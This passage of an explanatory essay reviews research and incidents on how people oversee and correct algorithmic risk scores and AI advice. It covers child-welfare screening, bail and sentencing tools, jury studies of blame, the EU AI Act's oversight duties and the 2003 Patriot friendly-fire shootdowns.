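Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the top group, they investigated overscored cases at about the same rate as correctly scored ones. They still investigated 57% of families with a mistaken mandatory label, though they would have investigated some of these families anyway, because the label was only one of several reasons to investigate.

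Underscored families tended to have longer records, because replacing a family's history with zeros makes no difference if there is no history. Staff could read those records for themselves. Comparing underscored cases with others therefore partly compares different kinds of families. Some recalculated scores also differed because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think this had little effect on scores.

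An overridden score also does not show that anyone noticed an error. A screener who heard a frightening report could investigate despite a score of 12 without suspecting that the score should have been 19. Staff apparently corrected for many wrong scores one at a time without discovering that the software was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score.

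### Why the screeners did better

The screeners who resisted bad scores and the examiners who followed the rank differed less than it first appears. The tool changed which families the screeners investigated, and the examiners usually reached the same conclusion about a true match wherever it was in the list. But the screeners had several advantages.

Independent information mattered most. A screener had the call itself and could open the county's records, which still contained the history the tool had lost. In the checking rule, d was high for exactly the errors this fault produced. An examiner had only the two prints, which the software had already compared, and the volunteers who compared faces were in the same position. If a poor-quality print is ambiguous, nothing else on the screen can resolve it, so the rank or the label can sway the decision.

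Screeners had also learned to do the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would read the raw records as skillfully, but they can't tell from their data. If the skill comes from years of working unaided, a study done soon after a tool is introduced will make human review look safer than it will be ten years later.

The display may also have helped, because it showed a score with no explanation, and staff who wanted to understand a case had to look at the records. A summary of the main risk factors might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have led staff to think they had already seen the history. Finally, screeners had a broader decision to make than the score covered. They had to decide whether a family needed an investigation now, which also depends on what the caller said and how recently someone last visited, so they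 had reasons to depart from a score even when it was right.

Other professionals have been less successful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the bail judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. Bail judges must predict what a stranger will do over the coming months, and they may have no private information comparable to what a screener hears on a phone call.

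People's willingness to correct a wrong score may also depend on which mistake they would rather make. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where officials sometimes made arithmetic mistakes when calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to follow mistakenly short recommendations for violent offences but to discount recommendations that were mistakenly long.

### Judges with other aims

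Virginia began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cutoff triggered a recommendation to divert the person from prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

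Regression discontinuity comes close to random assignment in real sentencing decisions. But it measures the combined effect of the score and the recommendation, and only for people near the cutoff.

The tool's recommendation influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion and appeared to use the scores less over time. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. They reached similar conclusions in the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024).

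One reason is that judges and the tool's designers wanted different things. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may have examined the case closely and agreed with the tool about the risk, so departing from a score is not a good measure of scrutiny.

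Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to use their discretion to be lenient towards White defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Virginia designed its tool for sex offenders solely to allow longer sentences for people with high scores, yet average sentences fell. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score may have protected judges from some of those consequences. Stevenson and Doleac call this explanation the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. They could not test it directly, but a change in Kentucky's bail law provided better evidence.

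### Cover for bail judges in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge and describes the case, and the judge decides within a few minutes whether to require money for release. In 2011 the officers were using a checklist that gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for risk of rearrest or failing to appear in court, but judges heard only the risk level, not the points. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist. A pending case counts for 7 points, and a missed court date, a previous misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse count for 2 each. Someone with all four has 13 points and is "moderate" risk. Having once missed a traffic hearing adds 1 point, which makes the same person "high" risk.

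In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the points. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to test two theories. If a recommendation matters only because it informs judges about risk, the law should have had no effect, because judges could already hear the risk level. If a recommendation also makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, judges should have become more lenient toward low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

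The second theory starts from the fact that only one kind of mistake is visible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see it. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody ever finds out. In Albright's model, a judge chooses leniency when

The probability of misconduct if the defendant is released, multiplied by how bad that misconduct would be for the judge, is less than the probability of detention if the judge requires money bail, multiplied by how bad detaining someone would be for the judge.

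Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, for which the judge expects 10 units of blame. If the judge requires money bail, there is a 50% chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 2 units. The expected loss is 2 units for release without money bail and 1 unit for requiring it, so the judge requires it. Now suppose a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, which reduces the judge's part to 4 units. The expected loss for release without money bail falls to 0.8 units, so the judge chooses release, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

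Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges were lenient in roughly 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate in high-risk cases.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Low-risk and high-risk defendants differ in many ways, so Albright also compared people on either side of the two cutoffs.

| Cutoff | What differs across it | Gap in leniency before the law | Gap after the law |
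|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 points | Low or moderate level | 7.9 percentage points | 9.9 percentage points |
| 13 or 14 points | Moderate or high level, and after the law also the recommendation | 6.5 percentage points | 12.7 percentage points |

At the upper cutoff, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points once the recommendation existed. Judges were lenient in only 16% of cases with 14 points, so the growth equals about 40% of that rate. Comparing the gap before and after the law removes the effect of other differences across the cutoff that were present in both periods. This matters because people with 14 points were noticeably more likely to have a felony conviction than people with 13.

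The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so part of the increase could come from judges who had never used it before. Albright estimated the size of this effect at the lower cutoff, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. At that cutoff, the gap before the law was 80% of the gap afterwards, which suggests judges were already using the level in about 80% of cases. Even if the level caused the whole 6.5-point gap at the upper cutoff, using it in every case would have widened that gap by only about 1.6 points. That leaves at least 4.6 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 30%.

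These estimates rely on less than three months of data from before the law, so they are less precise than they look. But Albright's other check supports them. Leniency towards people arrested for a misdemeanour with no risk factors rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though a "low risk" label gives a judge almost no new information about them.

Decisions around the lower cutoff also suggest that labels influence judges. People with 5 and 6 points have almost the same risk, but judges were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to be lenient when the label was "low" rather than "moderate".

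### Was it the blame?

The Kentucky results make it unlikely that recommendations influence judges only by informing them about which defendants are riskier. But the results do not show that judges were thinking about blame. Albright had no measure of the blame that judges expected or received, and supports the argument about blame with anecdotes. In New York, for example, judges have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

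Other explanations fit the same data. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature and they felt they should. They also had to give a reason to override it, and even that small effort can matter in a call that lasts a few minutes. Or they may have used the recommendation to interpret the risk level. A judge who hears "moderate" doesn't know whether the chance of misconduct is 10% or 40%, and might infer from the law that it is low enough for release. This last explanation is less convincing for people with no risk factors, whose low risk was already obvious.

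Another abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* more cautiously attributes the results to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" without mentioning liability. A sharper test would be whether the recommendation had more effect on judges about to face an election, since they had the most to lose from a visible mistake.

Fear of blame remains a good explanation, partly because it also accounts for Virginia's unexpected leniency towards sex offenders. Before the law, Kentucky judges could already have cited a "moderate" label as an excuse, but the recommendation had a large additional effect. If the blame explanation is right, an official recommendation to act seems to protect a decision-maker better than a grade that leaves the action to them. The records can't show whether judges also examined cases less closely, because they don't include what judges and officers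 discussed.

Whoever writes the recommendation also decides whether it shields lenient or harsh decisions from blame. Kentucky's legislature set the cutoff for recommending leniency at 14 points, so that 90% of cases fell below it. According to Albright, a cutoff that matched what judges were already doing would have used the same checklist to recommend leniency only for people with fewer than 4 points.

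A harsh recommendation could expose a judge to more blame for being lenient. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A tool that recommended detention too often could therefore lead judges to jail people they would otherwise have released. Those mistakes would be hard to discover, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

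## How observers and legal rules assign blame

If Kentucky's judges followed the bail recommendation to avoid blame, they assumed that people put less blame on someone who did what the system recommended. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking readers to judge who is at fault in vignettes, short written cases in which a person aided by a machine makes a harmful mistake. In most of these vignettes, the machine gives a warning or a recommendation without a confidence score.

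### Drivers and their cars

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; journal version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup that could override it, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility on a scale up to 100. The researchers combined the two ratings, and for machines they also averaged the ratings of the car and the company that made it.

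In some crashes, the main driver made the right decision and the backup wrongly overrode it. People then blamed the backup about equally whether it was a human or a machine. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing. Both had made a mistake, and people blamed the human more. These are the ratings from the second experiment:

| Car | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
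|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human fails to step in | 70 | 60 |
| Human drives, machine fails to step in | 73 | 49 |
| Machine drives alone | – | 76 |

The machine made the same mistake in the first and last rows, but people blamed it less when a human could have stepped in. The first experiment, with 786 participants, found the same thing. Participants rated the humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the gap. But the gap disappeared in a third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

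An operator who approves a wrong output is in a similar position to the human in the first row, except that the car acts unless the human stops it. The results from Awad and colleagues support one part of the moral crumple zone idea, that a human's presence draws blame away from the machine. They don't show that observers blame people who could not have prevented the harm, because the study did not vary how much chance the human had to react.

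Observers sometimes blame the AI about as much as the human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), average blame was 65 for the AI and 62 for the human, and the split depended heavily on how much agency the AI had in the story.

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) studied something closer to a decision-support system, an AI assistant that warns a driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100. When there was a crash, they rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been on than if it had been off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still held the driver more responsible than the assistant, by 68 points. When there was no crash, participants gave the active assistant about as much credit as the driver.

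Longin and colleagues then gave 194 people the same crash scenario, but with a warning device that was not described as AI. Switching this device on did not raise its responsibility rating. They conclude that people see a human as sharing responsibility with AI but not with an ordinary tool, even though participants described both devices as tools.

The evidence for this is stronger for the device than for the driver. With the ordinary device on, the driver's rating still averaged 17 points lower. This difference was not significant in the main statistical model, but the reported 95% interval for it runs from about 6 to 29 points. Any working warning system may therefore slightly reduce the responsibility assigned to the driver.

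People may hold a decision-maker less responsible without punishing them less. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people held decision-makers slightly less responsible for following a human's advice than for following an AI's, but did not punish them less.

### Doctors who reject the AI's advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356 after comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision,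 so a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024. The study included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries decide between experts hired by each side.

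| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. The AI's advice therefore affected the rating more than medical custom did, even though harm to a patient after the doctor followed the advice is a reason to think the advice was wrong.

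Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the AI's support had an effect of only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. Public attitudes may have changed, but the two experiments also worded the question differently. German doctors were more lenient overall and gave the AI's support more weight when the dose was nonstandard (0.76 points) than when it was standard (0.24).

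Neither experiment measured what share of people would find the doctor liable. Almost all the averages were above the midpoint of 4, so a typical participant leaned towards thinking that a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. The AI displayed no confidence score, and participants could not know whether the doctor had good reason to doubt it.

These results give doctors a reason to accept advice they doubt, at least when it matches standard care. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is sure the advice will hurt the patient should still reject it, because avoiding the harm also avoids the lawsuit, but that reasoning is less helpful to a doctor who is only 60% sure.

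### A radiologist who missed a finding

Neither experiment included a doctor working without AI, so they can't show whether agreeing with the AI reduces blame or disagreeing increases it. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, did include one, and it came closest to testing whether showing a probability changes blame.

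The 1,334 participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Each decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
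| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive findings are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist got no clear protection when the AI made the same mistake, since the differences from the version without AI are small enough to be chance. When the AI caught the finding, the radiologist fared worse by 17 points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something the AI found could be legally worse than missing it without AI.

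Telling jurors the error rates reduced blame in the bleed case by 16 points when the AI had missed the finding and by 24 points when it had found it. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, summarise the study as showing that information about the AI's precision lowered perceived liability. But the reductions in the cancer case were only 7 and 6 points. Roughly 136 people read each version, so differences that small could easily be due to chance.

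The 1% error rate means that an all-clear is right 99% of the time, which gives the radiologist an excuse for accepting one, as a score of 0.99 might. The 50% error rate gives the radiologist an excuse for dismissing the AI when it disagrees.

The second excuse is weaker than jurors seem to have thought. When a flag is right half the time, a flagged scan has a considerable chance of showing a brain bleed. Under the checking rule, a second look that costs £20 and catches half the bleeds the radiologist missed is worthwhile if a missed bleed does more than £80 of harm. Jurors could reply that the radiologist had already examined the scan and so had better evidence than the flag. Still, they should excuse a radiologist who looked again after a flag with a 50% accuracy rate much more than one who didn't.

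The experiment also did not test most of the effects a confidence score might have. The rates described the AI's average performance, and every juror who saw a rate for a given kind of finding saw the same one. The experiment did not compare the blame for a radiologist who dismissed a flag that was 50% likely to be right with the blame for one who dismissed a flag that was 95% likely to be right. It also did not test the blame for a radiologist who accepted an all-clear that the AI had marked as doubtful, a case in which the score should serve as a warning.

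### Credit for looking twice

Bernstein and colleagues used the brain bleed case again in *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026). The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, and 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The second figure is close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the first study.

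Scrutiny can therefore reduce blame even when it doesn't prevent the error. This gives operators a reason to check more closely, but they can also benefit from checks that catch little, because jurors learn that a second review happened but not how likely it was to find anything. A second review also uses some of the time AI was supposed to save. According to AJMC (2026), it is not known whether reviewing a scan twice reduces perceived liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

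More information about a system does not always change who gets blamed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blamed an AI, its developer and its user about as much when the AI could explain its decisions as when it couldn't. In Penn State's account of the radiology research, Bernstein also cautions that people's perceptions of AI and human liability are changing quickly.

### Does displayed confidence change blame?

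Very few studies have varied a system's displayed confidence and then measured blame. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did so in a survey of 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. Participants read about an AI that prescribes on its own but can refer a case to a human. In two scenarios, the AI referred the case and communicated its confidence, which was "low" in one and "high" in the other, with no percentage. In both, a clinician agreed with the AI and recorded why, and the patient then had a serious reaction. Participants rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5.

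They rated the overseeing clinician 0.16 points lower when the AI had been highly confident. The difference is in the direction suggested by the excuse-or-warning prediction, but it is about 3% of the scale. LaRocco and colleagues treated the comparison as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

The scenarios make the result harder to interpret because an AI that refers cases when its confidence is low should not normally refer one when its confidence is high. Participants may have wondered why it did. They could also become defendants themselves, so jurors might be less willing than they were to accept the AI's confidence as an excuse. Most participants came from a single university hospital system.

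In two other scenarios, the AI prescribed without communicating its confidence or referring the case. Participants held the AI company slightly more responsible, by 0.29 points, when the AI had been highly confident than when it had not. When the clinician saw the AI's confidence, high confidence slightly reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the clinician.

Across all four scenarios, participants assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals. The difference was smallest when the clinician had agreed with an AI recommendation presented as uncertain. LaRocco and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians accept responsibility when they have a real chance to judge. Some written comments were less accepting of responsibility, with one clinician writing that if clinicians were "held responsible at all", they "would never want to use AI".

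A stronger experiment would show jurors the same wrong recommendation with a confidence score of 55%, 75% or 95%, or with no score. It would also vary whether the operator had time to check the recommendation. This would test whether a score protects operators from blame and whether jurors consider what an operator could realistically have done.

### Where the AI's share goes

An AI can't be made to pay damages, even when people blame it, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the AI's share of the fault. They asked 199 US adults to divide fault for harms such as an AI agent deleting a business's data between the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

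About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told all participants that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had originally assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second division, this participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

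In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of this happened because participants scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The figure was 27% under a stricter measure that counts only increases beyond this proportional scaling.

Here the user is usually someone who gave the AI instructions rather than an employee reviewing its output, so the percentages may not apply to operators. But the experiment shows that the responsibility people gave the AI assistant in the driving vignettes might not reduce the driver's liability in court. When people can no longer assign responsibility to the AI, they could assign some of its share to the driver.

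### What courts and inquiries do

A vignette isolates one difference between cases, but jurors in a real lawsuit hear competing experts, see records and argue with one another before reaching a verdict. Many malpractice claims never reach a jury, as Tobia and colleagues note, but lawyers' predictions of what a jury would do still affect settlements.

The person a court blames may also not be the one who pays. Under American law, an employer generally pays for its employees' negligence at work. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for being liable for all the damages. A benefits officer whom jurors blame for a wrong decision may therefore pay the claimant nothing but could still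 lose their job.

Official inquiries can disagree with the public and with each other. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. According to Awad and colleagues, the press spread an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. The US road safety regulator did not find Tesla at fault. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not decide liability, cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods.

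Criminal courts deal with individuals more readily than with system design. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, Uber's poor oversight, and the company's failure to address the complacency that automation can cause. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

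A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida assigned 67% of the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla* to a driver who had reached for a dropped phone with Autopilot on, and 33% to Tesla. This split resembles the results of Awad and colleagues' vignettes in which the human driver and the automated car both erred and the human got more of the blame. Although Tesla had the smaller share of the fault, the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against it.

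None of these drivers saw a confidence score, and all three had stopped watching the road, so their cases provide little evidence about an operator who studied an output carefully and still approved it.

### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems before anything goes wrong. It places them mainly on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Three of its articles bear directly on operators:

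- **Article 13** requires the provider to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and how to interpret its output.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system performs.

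These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a regulation delaying them entered into force on 27 July. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the systems built into products include medical devices. Radiologists could therefore wait eight months longer than police analysts for these protections.

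Article 13 gives operators some of the information they need, if the deployer passes it on. It does not require a confidence score for each case or proof that a displayed score is calibrated. A provider might report high overall accuracy even though most of the software's flags are wrong, as in the earlier benefits example.

Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself, as the training in the cockpit experiments showed. The authority to override helps more, but it does little for an operator who has no independent evidence.

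Article 26 comes closest to giving operators the means to find such evidence, because "necessary support" could include time and access to other records. But it sets no minimum time per case or limit on caseload. An agency could train its officers, give them an override button and still expect each to clear 200 flags a day. In the checking rule's terms, that would leave c high and d low. Regulators or courts may decide that this is not adequate support, but operators can't rely on such a decision yet.

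The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Two people who compare the same blurry image can still make the same mistake.

Putting these duties on organisations should make it harder to leave all the blame with the operator. An investigator could ask whether the deployer provided training and support. But the deployer's records can also hurt the operator. If they show that a trained person had the authority to reject the output, but not how little time that person had, the approval will look like a free choice.

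### Human judgment in US weapons policy

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version applies this requirement to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and prioritise targets and suggest them to the operator.

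The directive also calls for realistic testing, training in what the system can and cannot do, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions. It does not require the interface to show a probability that an identification is correct.

The directive also makes the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons responsible for using them with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. But it doesn't define how much judgment is "appropriate" or guarantee operators a minimum time to decide or a second source of information. This flexibility accommodates both an operator defending a ship from a missile, who has only seconds, and a planner choosing a building to strike, who may have days. It also lets the commander decide how long the planner gets. Because the directive covers weapon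 systems, it may not apply to software that only suggests targets to a planning staff and controls no weapon.

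## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries sometimes had a minute or less to judge whether the system should fire. A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van, where a small crew watches the objects the radar tracks. Software classifies each object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which gives the operator a weaker role than in an ordinary decision-support system.

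The Patriot batteries' main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that the batteries had no general air defence role but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

### Three incidents in eleven days

Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

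On 24 or 25 March (accounts differ), the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier. According to UPI (2003), White wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns.

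Two accounts of this shootdown conflict. In Hawley's version, commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's aircraft.

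US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different version, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the command centre each mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. The matching reports raised the operators' own confidence rather than a score on a screen, making them "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

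Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if they make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose a missile and a false alarm are equally likely at first, and one battery's report makes a missile 90% likely. A second, independent report would raise that to about 99%. If the same interference affected both radars, the second report would add nothing.

### How often Patriot was wrong

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against real ballistic missiles. The other two, or 18%, were fratricides, the military's term for attacks on one's own side.

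Patriot labelled ten of its 11 targets ballistic missiles, and nine of those labels were right. It labelled the other target, the Tornado, an anti-radiation missile. One case is far too few to estimate an error rate, but Patriot's good record with ballistic missiles was little reason to trust its anti-radiation missile label.

The 18% is also compatible with a very low error rate per sortie. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so US Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500. As with the benefits software, rare errors made up a large share of the system's actions because real targets were also rare.

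### The Tornado engagement, step by step

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry, whose account of the engagement runs as follows:

1. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar began to track the Tornado, the second of a pair, as it descended towards its base.
2. The software compared the track with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These covered many types of missile from around the world, and the Tornado's flight profile fitted them as it began to descend.
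3. A symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them.
4. The battery sent the Tornado an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. It got no answer, so the track met all the classification criteria.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.
6. The rules of engagement let them fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and they did.

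The software used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a hostile missile. An operator who treated the missing reply as separate evidence for that classification would therefore have counted it twice.

The aircraft could also have identified itself through a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The Board thought this made the accident more likely, but loading them might not have prevented it. The Board's best explanation for why the Tornado did not identify itself was a failed power supply. If that disabled the whole transponder, a Mode 1 check would have failed too.

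Waiting would have been a better check. The Board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Under the checking rule, the high chance of catching the error has to be weighed against the added danger to the battery if the missile was real.

How much blame the crew deserve depends partly on how long they had, and the figures vary widely. Hawley puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the Tornado's destruction at three minutes, which includes the missile's flight. Ten seconds leaves almost no time to check anything, but a minute might have been enough to watch the track a little longer or radio the neighbouring battery.

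### A symbol, not a score

None of the public accounts mentions a probability, rating or other measure of uncertainty on the display of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew had a class label and had received no IFF reply. Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown likewise describe a missile track but mention no score.

This does not quite prove that the system offered nothing more. The US Army board's reports were classified, as was the Defense Science Board's full report, whose public summary criticises Patriot's displays without describing them. Hawley also reports that the Army later taught trainees to query the system to confirm or reject a classification, so operators could get further information at some stage, but they had to ask for it.

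### What the inquiries found

The RAF Board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training, the battery's isolation and the Tornado's IFF fault. Some had nothing to do with the battery. For example, the aircraft's route planners had not considered where Patriot missiles could reach. The Tornado's crew could follow the procedure for returning with a broken transponder only if they knew about the fault, and they may have had no warning in the cockpit.

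Central Command found that the failure of the British aircraft's transponder caused the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin, however, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004).

The US Army board criticised the Army more harshly. Hawley quotes its finding that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and its complaint that training emphasised "rote drills". Crews learned to perform routines reliably but got little practice in deciding when a routine was wrong. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) quotes the board's criticism of a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

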